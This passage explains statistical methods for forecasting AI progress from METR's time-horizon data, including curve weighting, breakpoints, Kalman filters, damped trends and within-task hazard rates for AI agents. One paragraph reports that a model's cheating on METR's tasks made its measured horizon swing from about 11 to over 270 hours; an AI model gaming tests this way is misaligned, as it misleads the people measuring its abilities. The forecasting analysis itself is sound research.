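The starting level matters least, as it did for Kwa and colleagues. For 125-year tasks, the choice of curve affects the forecast date more than any dispute about success rates. For month-long tasks, the linear and quadratic curves give dates only 10 months apart, and Moss's stricter success threshold would matter more.

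Testing each assumption separately does not show their combined effect. Switching from the linear to the quadratic curve brings 125-year tasks forward by 31 months, and requiring 80% on a random task delays them by 25, so adding the two effects gives a date 6 months earlier. In Moss's results, making both changes brings the date forward by 19 months. The stricter threshold requires the same number of extra doublings on either curve, but those doublings take about half as long on the quadratic curve.

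The forecast also extrapolates to much longer tasks, and the table does not vary this second extrapolation. METR's longest tasks take 30 hours, and 125 years of work is more than 8,000 times as long. Moss assumes that difficulty keeps rising with the logarithm of task length over that whole range. Nguyen and Fithian let this relation bend, and their versions predicted left-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used. The overall trend hardly changed, because the stretch where difficulty is flat, between 2 and 30 minutes, is a small part of the range. But they saw no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line. The long milestones will come sooner than any of these curves implies if difficulty levels off beyond 30 hours, and later if it rises more steeply.

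The forecast dates also depend on what "month" means. METR counts a month as 167 working hours. A calendar month has about 730 hours, which takes 2.1 more doublings to reach, or nine months at Moss's doubling time. Extrapolating from o1's horizon at METR's very similar doubling time gives a horizon of one working month in late 2027. That is about 10 months before Moss's linear date, so Moss probably counted calendar time. If so, the linear dates are about nine months too late for a working month, and the other dates are late by less.

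### Weighting the curves

A forecaster who can't choose between curves can give each one a weight and combine their dates. Bayesian stacking can set the weights from the data by finding the mixture of curves that best predicts results left out of the fitting. Korenblit, a data science student who extended Moss's model, used it to compare a single line with two lines that meet at a breakpoint. The breakpoint fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times as steep. The broken line got 64% of the weight, but Korenblit noted that the two fitted almost equally well and called the result a lean towards the broken line.

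Such a weight measures how useful a curve is for predicting the kind of data already collected, not the probability that the curve is right. Curves that give similar values for past data can get quite different weights because of small differences in fit. For a forecast several years ahead, forecasters have to base the weights mostly on judgement about mechanisms, such as limits on computing power or AI's help with research.

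In Moss's example, a forecaster expects faster-than-exponential growth and gives the quadratic and power-law curves equal weight. That forecaster would expect AI to complete 125-year tasks at 80% success around June 2030 for a typical task and April 2031 for a random one.

A fuller report would also include the linear and saturating curves, as the next table does for 125-year tasks at 50% success. The weights are only illustrative, and the dates are approximate because the calculation treats each curve's posterior as a bell curve with a different width on each side of its centre.

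| Linear | Quadratic | Power law | Saturating | Median date | Middle half of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | mid-2032 | early 2032 to end of 2032 |
| 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% | late 2031 | spring 2030 to autumn 2032 |
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | late 2030 | late 2029 to spring 2032 |

The range of forecast dates is less than a year with a constant growth rate and about two and a half years with the mixtures. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the linear curve to the quadratic one brings the median forward by a year. The saturating curve almost never reaches the target, so a 90% upper limit on the date could be arbitrarily far in the future. The forecaster should therefore give the median and the chance that AI never reaches the target.

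If a report publishes each curve's weight next to its dates, readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the forecast. The report should also state the success threshold, the target length and how many hours it counts as a month, since each of these can move the date by months or years.

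## Estimating a rate that is itself changing

A forecaster can estimate the current growth rate with a method that allows the rate to change, instead of fitting one curve to the whole record. These methods differ mainly in how fast they discard old data. With a method that discards it quickly, a forecaster detects changes early but often mistakes noise for a change.

The methods are easiest to compare on one short series. The table shows the longest 50% time horizon among models released by the end of each quarter. The figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and from measurements METR added on the same tasks. The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes, so an increase of 1 means the horizon has doubled.

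| End of quarter | Record holder | Horizon (minutes) | Log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, June and September 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 (November version) | 3.6 | 1.85 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 2.00 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 3.46 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 19 | 4.25 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 38 | 5.25 |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 5.91 |
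| June 2025 | o3 | 121 | 6.92 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 214 | 7.74 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 394 | 8.62 |

### How far back to look

The simplest method is to fit a constant rate to recent data only, so the forecaster need only choose an estimation window. A long window mixes in old rates, and a fitted line gives roughly the rate at the window's midpoint. A short window leaves few readings to average out the noise.

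Suppose the growth rate jumped by Δ some time ago. A forecaster has n readings of the rate from after the jump and adds k readings from before it. Each reading has a random error with standard deviation σ. If the forecaster averages them all, the expected squared error of the estimated rate is

(k/(k+n))²·Δ² + σ²/(k+n)

The first term is the squared bias from the old readings, and the second is the noise that remains after averaging. This is the simplest case of a formula in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006), which shows that a forecaster should often keep some data from before a break.

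For example, suppose the growth rate rose once, by 1 doubling per year, and the forecaster has four readings since then, each off by about 2 doublings per year. Averaging only those four gives an expected squared error of 1.00. Including four older readings lowers it to 0.75, and including twelve gives 0.81. If the rate had risen by 3 doublings per year instead, including even one old reading would raise the error from 1.00 to 1.16. Old data therefore help most when the change was small, there are few readings since then, and the old readings were less noisy than the new ones.

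In the series above, the horizon barely grew in 2023, then grew by about 0.95 doublings per quarter after March 2024, with a scatter of about a quarter of a doubling. Under the formula, a change in growth rate that large means dropping all the data from before it.

In practice a forecaster knows neither the date nor the size of a break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest two ways around this:

- **Pick one window.** Try many starting dates, use each window to forecast the last few observations, and keep the window that forecast them best. This suits a large, clear break.
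- **Average over windows.** Make a forecast from every window and combine them, either equally or with more weight on the windows that did well. This suits small breaks, which are hard to date.

They also advise using a window of at least two or three data points for each number the forecaster has to estimate. A straight line has two such numbers, so it needs at least four to six points.

Averaging the rates from METR's three published windows illustrates the second method. The doubling times since 2019, 2023 and 2024 correspond to 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year, which average 2.9, or one doubling every 125 days. Both methods assume that the rate will not break again before the forecast date.

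Researchers also choose windows by judgement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses METR's rate since 2023 because people began applying frontier AI to research around then. The paper multiplies this rate by a constant to estimate how fast AI gets cheaper at a fixed task, so using the rate since 2019, which is a third lower, would have lowered the estimate by a third. Small differences in the window can matter too. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, horizons doubled every four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and every three months for models from 2025 alone.

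### Placing a breakpoint

A breakpoint fit lets the data choose where the window starts. It takes the series as input and returns either one growth rate or two rates and a date:

1. Fit a single straight line to the logarithms and add up the squared misses. Call the total RSS.
2. For each possible break date, fit two lines that meet at that date, and keep the date with the smallest RSS.
3. Give each fit a score that penalises extra parameters, and choose the fit with the lower score.

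The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Epoch AI used for its piecewise line:

BIC = N·ln(RSS/N) + p·ln(N)

N is the number of data points and p is the number of fitted parameters. A line has two parameters, and a broken line has four (a starting level, two slopes and the break date). With 12 points, each parameter adds about 2.5 to the penalty.

On the quarterly series, the single line has an RSS of 5.05 and a BIC of about −5. The best broken line has an RSS of 0.22 and a BIC of about −38, so it fits much better even after BIC's penalty for extra parameters. The break falls in mid-February 2024, with a growth rate near zero before and 3.6 doublings a year after.

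That result looks more certain than it is, because BIC treats the 12 points as independent. The first three are the same GPT-4 measurement carried forward, so the flat stretch depends on very few models. The date of the acceleration is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024, eight months later than this fit does.

A break chosen after looking at the data needs stronger evidence than one specified in advance, because a search over many dates will find some date at which two lines fit noticeably better than one, even if the true rate never changed. The test that Gregory Chow published in 1960 assumes that the date is known beforehand. Later tests, such as Donald Andrews's from 1993, account for the search by requiring a larger improvement in fit. A forecaster who notices that METR's chart steepens in 2024 and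 then quotes "the trend since 2024" has fitted a breakpoint by eye without adjusting for the search.

### Letting the rate wander

A breakpoint fit assumes that the rate jumped once and was constant otherwise. A local linear trend instead lets the rate change a little in every period:

level(t) = level(t−1) + slope(t−1) + level shock

slope(t) = slope(t−1) + slope shock

reading(t) = level(t) + measurement error

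The forecaster sees only the readings and has to infer the level and the slope. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of both, along with how uncertain each one is. For every new reading, the filter predicts the level, measures how far off the prediction was, and corrects the level and the slope, each by a fraction of the error called a gain. The gains are large when the filter's estimates are uncertain and small when the reading is noisy.

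The run below uses a measurement error of 0.5 doublings, which matches METR's usual interval of about a factor of two either way. The level shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings, and the slope shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1 doublings per quarter. The starting slope is 0.5 doublings per quarter. These settings are illustrative.

The update for June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet arrived, works like this:

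1. **Predict.** In March the filter had a level of 2.02 and a slope of 0.09 doublings per quarter, so it predicts 2.11 for June.
2. **Compare.** The reading is 3.46, which is 1.35 doublings above the prediction.
3. **Find the gains.** The predicted level has a variance of 0.35 and the reading has a variance of 0.25. The gain for the level is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.25), or 0.58. The covariance between the errors in the slope and the predicted level is 0.10, so the gain for the slope is 0.10/0.60, or 0.17.
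4. **Correct.** The level becomes 2.11 + 0.58 × 1.35, or about 2.9. The slope becomes 0.09 + 0.17 × 1.35, or 0.32.

One model's unexpectedly high result raised the filter's estimate of the growth rate from 0.4 to 1.3 doublings a year. The readings for the next two quarters were also above the prediction, and by December 2024 the estimate was 2.5. A year later it was 3.4, with a standard error of about 0.8. The filter adjusted slowly because a single high reading could have been a measurement error.

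How slowly the estimate adjusts depends on the settings. With slope shocks three times as large, the estimate for December 2024 is 3.6 instead of 2.5. By December 2025 the two versions give 3.5 and 3.4, so the settings matter most just after a change, when a forecaster most needs a good estimate. Maximum likelihood can estimate the settings from the data, but 12 points with a single change provide little information about how often or how much the rate usually moves.

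### Shrinking the trend

A local linear trend forecasts that the latest slope will continue forever. A damped trend assumes that it will fade. The forecast for s periods ahead is

level + slope × (φ + φ² + … + φˢ)

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. With φ = 1 the result is an ordinary straight line, and with φ = 0 there is no trend at all. The level and slope usually come from exponential smoothing, which works much like the Kalman filter but keeps the gains fixed.

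Earlier results had suggested that forecasts improve when erratic trends are shrunk or ignored, so Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested damping on 1,001 series from a forecasting competition. *Why the damped trend works*, also by Gardner and McKenzie, quotes a review by Fildes and colleagues that calls damping a "benchmark forecasting method for all others to beat". On data from a later competition, M3, damping every series compared well with complicated procedures that chose a method for each one. Gardner nonetheless describes damping as virtually unknown outside a small group of academics.

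One interpretation of φ is the chance that the current trend survives another period. If a trend continues each period with probability φ and otherwise stops, its expected slope s periods from now is φˢ times today's. A forecaster who is unsure whether a trend will last should therefore shrink it more for dates further ahead.

With φ = 0.9 per quarter, the filter's slope for December 2025 gives 2.6 doublings in 2026 instead of 3.4. The forecast date for month-long tasks (167 working hours) moves from about May 2027 to about April 2028. Any φ below 1 also limits total growth, because the sum in brackets can never exceed φ/(1 − φ). Here that limit is 9, so the horizon would grow by at most about 7.5 more doublings and level off at about seven months of work.

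The chosen φ produces that ceiling, and nothing in the data supports it. Growth in the horizon has not faded since 2024, so fitting φ to this series would give a value at or near 1. The competition series were mostly business and economic data, in which trends often do fade. A reason to damp the AI trend would have to come from elsewhere, such as an expected limit on computing power. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months but had little confidence in this conclusion. Damping makes more sense for a forecast of 2030 than for one of next year.

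### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond use an even simpler estimate. They average the last m changes in the logarithm, which equals the total change over that window divided by m, so the readings between the first and last have no effect. The forecast starts at the latest observation and adds this average, called the drift, for each period ahead.

Their full formula for the expected squared error t periods ahead, with K for the standard deviation of the past changes, is

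K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

The middle factor corrects for having to estimate K from few data. With five changes (m = 5) it doubles the expected squared error, and with three or fewer the formula doesn't work. The errors follow Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

The last five changes in the quarterly series are 1.00, 0.66, 1.01, 0.82 and 0.88 doublings. The drift is 0.87 a quarter, or 3.5 doublings a year, and K is 0.14. The forecast for December 2026 is a horizon of 74 hours, with a 95% interval of 35 to 157 hours.

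The width of the interval depends on how much growth varied in the recent past. The same calculation made in December 2024 uses five quarterly changes that ranged from 0.04 to 1.46 doublings. It gives a forecast of 4.3 hours for December 2025, with an interval from 12 minutes to about 90 hours. The actual figure was 6.6 hours. By late 2025 the quarter with 1.46 doublings had dropped out of the five-quarter window, so the interval no longer reflected the possibility of another such jump.

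Data on other technologies suggest that the newer interval is too narrow. Across the improving technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, the yearly shocks were typically about as large as the yearly improvement. Transistors were steadier, with shocks about half as large. For the time horizon in 2025, the shocks were about a twelfth as large as the growth. AI progress could be unusually regular, but five quarters of data are too few to show it.

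Measuring progress against something other than time may not make the formula much more accurate. Wright's law, for example, ties costs to the total number of units ever produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested it against a constant yearly rate and found that when one was badly wrong, the other usually was too, in the same direction and by a similar amount. AI forecasts that use computing power instead of time may have the same problem, although computing power may slow down more abruptly than production usually does.

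### The methods side by side

The next table shows results from five methods applied to the quarterly series. The first pair of columns uses data up to December 2024, and the second pair uses all the data. Each forecast starts from the latest record, so the forecasts differ only in their estimated rates. Rates are in doublings a year, and the damped trend's rate is its average over the coming year.

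| Method | Rate, Dec 2024 | Forecast for Dec 2025 | Rate, Dec 2025 | Forecast for Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line since 2023 | 2.0 | 2.5 hours | 2.7 | 43 hours |
| Broken line | 4.2 | 11.7 hours | 3.6 | 82 hours |
| Local linear trend | 2.5 | 3.6 hours | 3.4 | 67 hours |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 hours | 2.6 | 40 hours |
| Random walk, last five changes | 2.8 | 4.3 hours | 3.5 | 74 hours |
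| Actual | | 6.6 hours | | |

Soon after the change in rate, the methods' forecasts differed by more than a factor of two. Four methods forecast too little progress for 2025 because they still gave weight to 2023. The broken line dropped 2023 but had only four points after the break, and it forecast too much. A year later, the three methods that had adapted and did not damp the trend all gave 3.4 to 3.6 doublings a year, and the single line was still well below them.

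Methods that react quickly to a change in the rate are also more sensitive to errors in the newest reading. If METR's figure for GPT-5.2 were one doubling too high, the estimated rate would be too high by 0.15 doublings a year for the single line, 0.33 for the broken line, 0.55 for the local linear trend and 0.8 for the random walk. Errors of this size are plausible. METR found that about 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length, and that the longest tasks are probably shorter than it assumes, which would inflate the newest models' horizons most. Its rough correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to under 8 but barely changes those of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

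The local linear trend and the random walk seem the most sensible defaults for a forecast a year ahead. Both adapt within a few quarters and come with an error estimate, which a forecaster should widen after a calm period.

### Scoring a method on what came later

The method that fits past data best is usually the most flexible one, so out-of-sample testing compares methods more fairly. The forecaster fits each method to the data up to some past date, measures its errors on the data that followed, and repeats this from later dates. Each fit can use all the data up to its date, as Epoch AI's did, or only the most recent m changes, as Farmer and Lafond's did.

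Farmer and Lafond used data on 53 technologies to check whether forecast errors grew as their formula predicted. Fitting each forecast to five past changes gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, enough for the test. Some of the technologies had sudden changes in trend, and the results include the errors these caused. Farmer and Lafond concluded that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless.

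When METR's rebuilt test came out, it had 11 record-setting models and one clear change of rate, which limits what a check can show.

The forecasts made in March, June and September 2024 all miss the same acceleration, so their three large errors are not independent and amount to one piece of evidence. Epoch AI made its first test forecasts of the time horizon from data up to January 2024, just before the acceleration, so its scores largely measure how accurate each curve was through that one change. Epoch AI tested its ranking by dropping observations in turn, but this cannot show how the curves would have ranked under a different history.

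The only change in the rate was also upward. A method that assumes acceleration therefore does well on 2024, but there are no data yet on how badly it would do when growth slows. The damped trend did worst in the table above, but it would have looked much better if progress had stalled in 2025.

Nobody could have made the December 2024 forecasts in the table at the time, because METR published its first horizons in March 2025 and measured these models on the current tasks only later. Testing a method on revised data can make it look better or worse than it would have at the time. The series above also predates March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its fitting method that it says had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

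Newer measurements don't settle the matter. The five methods, applied to the December 2025 data, forecast horizons between 10.5 and 12.3 hours for the end of March 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first gave Claude Opus 4.6 about 14.5 hours and then corrected this to 12.0, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours that easily contains all five forecasts. The test then ran short of hard tasks, since only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Cheating also made readings vary more than any method for estimating a rate can correct for. METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

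Because AI data is scarce, forecasters can test methods on many other technologies and then apply the one that performs best to AI. This is the best available check on a method's general reliability, but it assumes that the pace of AI progress changes about as often, and as sharply, as the rate of change in chemical or solar panel prices.

### Counting events whose rate changes

For events such as accidents or security incidents, the data are dates instead of levels, and the rate is the expected number of events per year. If the rate is constant, the best estimate is the number of events divided by the number of years. If the rate has been rising, this is too low an estimate of the current rate.

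Suppose a company records 25 incidents in five years, and the kth incident happens √k years after the start. The first comes at the end of year one, the fourth at the end of year two and the 25th at the end of year five, so the yearly counts are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The average is 5 a year, but the rate has reached 10 a year by the end. If the pattern continues, the company will have 11 incidents in the sixth year, and if it plans for the average, it will be prepared for fewer than half of them.

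A power-law Poisson process handles a rate that rises or falls smoothly. The expected number of events by time t is (t/η)^β, where η sets the scale and β the shape. The current rate is always β times the average rate so far, so the rate rises if β is above 1, falls if β is below 1 and is constant if β is exactly 1. (The Weibull model uses the same formula for the time until a single failure.) Given n events at times t₁ to tₙ, in a record of length T, the estimates are

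β = n / [ln(T/t₁) + ln(T/t₂) + … + ln(T/tₙ)]

current rate = β × n/T

Early events add larger terms to the denominator of the first formula than late events do, so β is high if most events came late. For the company, the estimated β is 2.2 and the estimated current rate is about 11 events a year.

A gamma-Poisson estimate gives old events less weight, without assuming a particular shape for the change in the rate. The forecaster tracks an effective count of events, a, and an effective length of record in years, b. Each year, the forecaster multiplies both by a discount δ between 0 and 1, then adds the new events to a and one year to b. The estimated rate is a/b, with a standard error of about (√a)/b. With δ = 1, all years count equally and the estimate is the plain average. The table starts a and b at zero.

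| Method | Estimated current rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (δ = 1) | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Discounted, δ = 0.7 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Discounted, δ = 0.5 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Power law | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| True rate | 10 | |

The plain average has the largest error despite having the smallest standard error, which covers only the noise in the counts and is calculated as if the rate were constant. Discounting reduces the error, but the estimate still lags because it averages over recent years and doesn't project the rise forward. The power law is the most accurate here because the example has exactly the shape it assumes. If the rate had jumped once and then stayed level, the power law would wrongly forecast a further rise, while the discounted estimate would catch up within a few years.

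Both methods also need the right measure of exposure. If the company's AI systems do three times as much work, incidents may triple even though each hour of work is just as safe. The forecaster should then add the hours of work to b instead of one year. Better reporting also raises the number of recorded incidents even if safety is unchanged, and it is harder to correct for because nobody knows how many earlier incidents went unrecorded.

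The power law is fitted to event dates, so it can't be used for an event that has never happened, and the gamma-Poisson estimate then depends almost entirely on its starting values. Starting values of a = 1 and b = 50 are equivalent to a guess of 2% a year. After ten years without an event, the estimate falls to 1.7% without discounting and to 1.5% with δ = 0.9. If b is 500 instead, the starting guess is 0.2% a year, and the estimate after those ten years is still close to 0.2% without discounting.

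## Do AI agents fail at a constant rate during a task?

A hazard rate can also describe how an AI agent fails on a single task. An agent works in many steps, so a longer task gives it more chances to go wrong. In 2025 Toby Ord proposed that an agent's chance of going wrong is the same at every point in a task. He changed his mind in early 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data suggested that the hazard falls as the task goes on. Newer work casts doubt on that conclusion too. In all of this work, a task's length is the time a person takes to complete it, as in METR's time horizon.

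### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asks why an agent that can do eight-hour tasks can't do 16-hour ones, when a 16-hour task looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. His answer is that the chance of making a mistake grows with the length of the task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each eight-hour task has only a 25% chance of completing two in a row.

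Suppose that a task is a chain of subtasks, that failing any one of them ruins the whole, and that the chance of failure per minute of human work is fixed. The success rate then falls exponentially with the task length t:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of 10 hours succeeds at 50% of 10-hour tasks, 25% of 20-hour tasks and 12.5% of 30-hour tasks. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same number:

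T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it, since ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.0145. An agent with a 10-hour half-life could therefore do tasks of only about nine minutes with 99% reliability. Each further nine (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord drew this curve over METR's charts for six agents and judged that it fitted roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. He preferred it because it was simpler, and left a formal test to others.

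Some of METR's results already fitted a constant hazard rate poorly. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts about three times. The human results were further off. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts less than 1% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was above 20%.

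### Hamilton's falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, the next simplest model in survival analysis:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

Here λ sets the scale, and k determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard at time t is

k·λ·(λt)^(k−1)

which falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. If k is exactly 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's.

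Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model he tested, which means that their hazard falls during a task. The best models had a k between 0.6 and 0.9. For people, k was about 0.37, which suggests that their hazard falls more steeply. Better models had a lower λ, but he found no link between k and a model's size or ability.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction. The Weibull's better fit alone did not convince him, because it has an extra parameter, but he also found that its shape parameter, k, was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls during a task. By his reading, most agents cluster around k = 0.6.

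Estimates for single models are noisy, though. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k more like a person's, because its 50% horizon was long while its 80% horizon was ordinary. He was puzzled to find that its k was similar to other agents' and its λ was similar to people's.

If k stays the same while λ falls, every horizon grows by the same factor, so halving λ doubles the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons. This agrees with METR's first estimates, in which the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. It also fits a later METR check, in which the version of METR's formula that best predicted left-out tasks gave every AI the same slope.

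Horizons can double without the hazard halving, however. Lowering the hazard at all times by some factor lengthens every horizon by that factor only if the hazard is constant, although Ord wrote in the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that this holds whatever the shape of the curve. With k = 0.6, halving the hazard throughout the task multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2. Doubling the horizons takes a cut of only about a third, so a forecaster who assumed a constant hazard would overestimate how quickly agents' error rates are falling.

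### The error from assuming a constant hazard

The next table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The last column uses METR's log-logistic formula for the success rate, with its steepness β set to 0.83 to match the Weibull curve's steepness at 10 hours.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
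| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 87% |
| 5 hours | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 13% |

If the hazard falls during a task, a constant-hazard forecast underestimates failures on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and overestimates them on longer ones. On six-minute tasks, it predicts about a sixth as many failures as the agent would have. On 100-hour tasks, it predicts almost no successes, although the agent would succeed about once in 16 attempts.

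These errors are calculated for a forecaster who knows the 50% horizon. A forecaster who had tested the agent only on one-hour tasks, and found 84% success, would predict a success rate of 0.84^10, or about 18%, on 10-hour tasks, when the true rate is 50%.

### The 99% horizon

The three curves differ most at very high success rates, which many practical uses require. The table gives the same agent's 99% horizon and how long it would take to grow to 10 hours at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

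| Curve | 99% horizon | Doublings needed to reach 10 hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 minutes | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Log-logistic | 2.4 minutes | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 31 seconds | 10.2 | 3.7 |

The constant-hazard forecast reaches the milestone a year and a half before the Weibull forecast, although both start from the same 50% horizon and use the same growth rate. The result also depends on k. With k = 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, the 99% horizon would be about 5.4 minutes.

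The Weibull and log-logistic curves in this example give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of about five. The gap can be larger when the curves are fitted separately to the data, and Ord reports a 99% horizon under the Weibull curve that is 1/20 of the log-logistic figure. If horizons double every 131 days, they take about a year and a half to grow by a factor of 20.

METR's data can't determine whether the log-logistic or the Weibull curve is right. Hamilton found that they fitted better for seven models each, and that the log-logistic fitted slightly better overall. The two give nearly the same horizons between 20% and 80% success. For Claude Opus 4.6, after a rough correction for errors in the human times, METR's 80% horizon was 1 hour 16 minutes with the log-logistic and 1 hour 14 minutes with the Weibull.

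Ord thinks the Weibull curve is slightly more plausible in advance, but that the main lesson is that 99% horizons are very uncertain. Hamilton estimates that comparing the curves where failures are as rare as 1 in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, whereas METR has 228.

### Easy tasks or a falling hazard?

METR's curve compares different tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't follow the hazard through any one task. Ord raised this problem himself in a 2025 footnote. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, so even if the hazard is constant within each task, it appears to fall when the tasks are pooled, because the long tasks that agents complete tend to be the easy ones.

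The reason the hazard falls matters when a fresh agent takes over partway through a task. Suppose the agent with k = 0.6 has correctly finished the first half of a 20-hour task. Its chance of finishing the rest is 35% divided by 50%, or 70%. If the hazard fell because the agent had become familiar with the task, a fresh agent taking over at this point would have only about a 50% chance. If the agent got this far because the task was easy, a fresh agent would also have a 70% chance.

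Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't be used to tell these explanations apart. In Zhao's model, every task's hazard has the same shape k but is scaled by the task's difficulty. A fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 is then compatible with any true k of 0.6 or more, including a constant or rising hazard. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and widely varying difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53.

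This weakens the argument that convinced Ord. All the models attempted largely the same tasks, so the same mix of easy and hard tasks could push the estimate of k below 1 for every model.

Repeated attempts at the same task contain more information. If a task of difficulty z has a success rate of exp(−z·t^k), the chance of succeeding twice is

exp(−2z·t^k) = exp(−z·(2^(1/k)·t)^k)

Succeeding twice on a task is therefore as likely as succeeding once on a task 2^(1/k) times as long, which is exactly twice as long if the hazard is constant. This also holds for the average over all tasks if the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

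For example, suppose an agent succeeds at 50% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks, and it attempts each two-hour task twice. If it succeeds both times on 36% of the two-hour tasks, its hazard is constant during a task. If it does so on 34%, the hazard falls, and if it does so on 42%, the hazard rises.

Zhao applied this test to the repeated runs in METR's two public data sets and found no model whose 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1. For the five leading models in the older data set, succeeding in two runs of a task was as likely as succeeding in one run of a task 18% to 35% longer, which corresponds to a k between about 2 and 4. That would mean the hazard rises steeply, the opposite of Hamilton's finding.

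The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than the evidence against relying on the fitted curve. In the newer data set, Zhao could compare runs launched at different times for only five leading models, and the interval excluded a constant hazard for three of them. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the interval included a constant hazard for all ten leading models. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent, and if they tend to fail together for some other reason, k comes out too high.

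Another possible explanation for a high k is that an agent consistently solves some tasks and consistently fails others. If it always solved some and never solved the rest, two successes would be as likely as one, and the formula would give an infinite k. METR's data are fairly close to this. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the 60% or so expected if success depended only on the AI and the length of the task.

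*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) also suggests that an agent's success depends a lot on the task. It describes a predictor for SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, that uses only fixed properties of each task, known before the agent starts work. Given one successful and one failed run, it rates the successful run as more likely to succeed about 84% of the time. Systems that monitor the agent during its work do about as well. For many tasks, failure may therefore depend mainly on whether the agent can do the task at all, which a chance of failure per minute describes poorly.

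### One task at several lengths

Researchers need to vary the length of the same task to find out whether the hazard changes within it. Several experiments do this with simple, repetitive work.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Every step was equally hard, and the models needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best of this group fell below 50% success within 15 steps. With a constant 1% error rate, success would not have fallen below 50% until step 69.

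Accuracy on individual steps fell as the run went on, so the hazard was rising. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of the model's earlier answers. Accuracy at step 100 was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, which suggests that long inputs cause part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the record. Larger models were no less affected by these errors, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected.

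In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models repeat operations such as replacing letters or adding integers. Their success rate fell faster than exponentially with the number of repetitions and collapsed around a characteristic length. The results ruled out independent errors at each step for every model and task.

Within a single task, an agent's failure rate can rise in one part and stay constant in another. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found that models made more errors in recognising repeated items as a run got longer, but made none in keeping a counter. The extra errors came from items last seen long before and from new items mistaken for repeats. The models did not get worse at recognising items they had seen a fixed number of steps earlier.

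Repetitive tests, such as adding numbers, show that hazards can rise within a task, but they don't show that hazards rise in software projects. An agent working on a large program may well make fewer mistakes in the second half of the job because it has learned how the program works, whereas adding numbers teaches it nothing that would reduce later mistakes.

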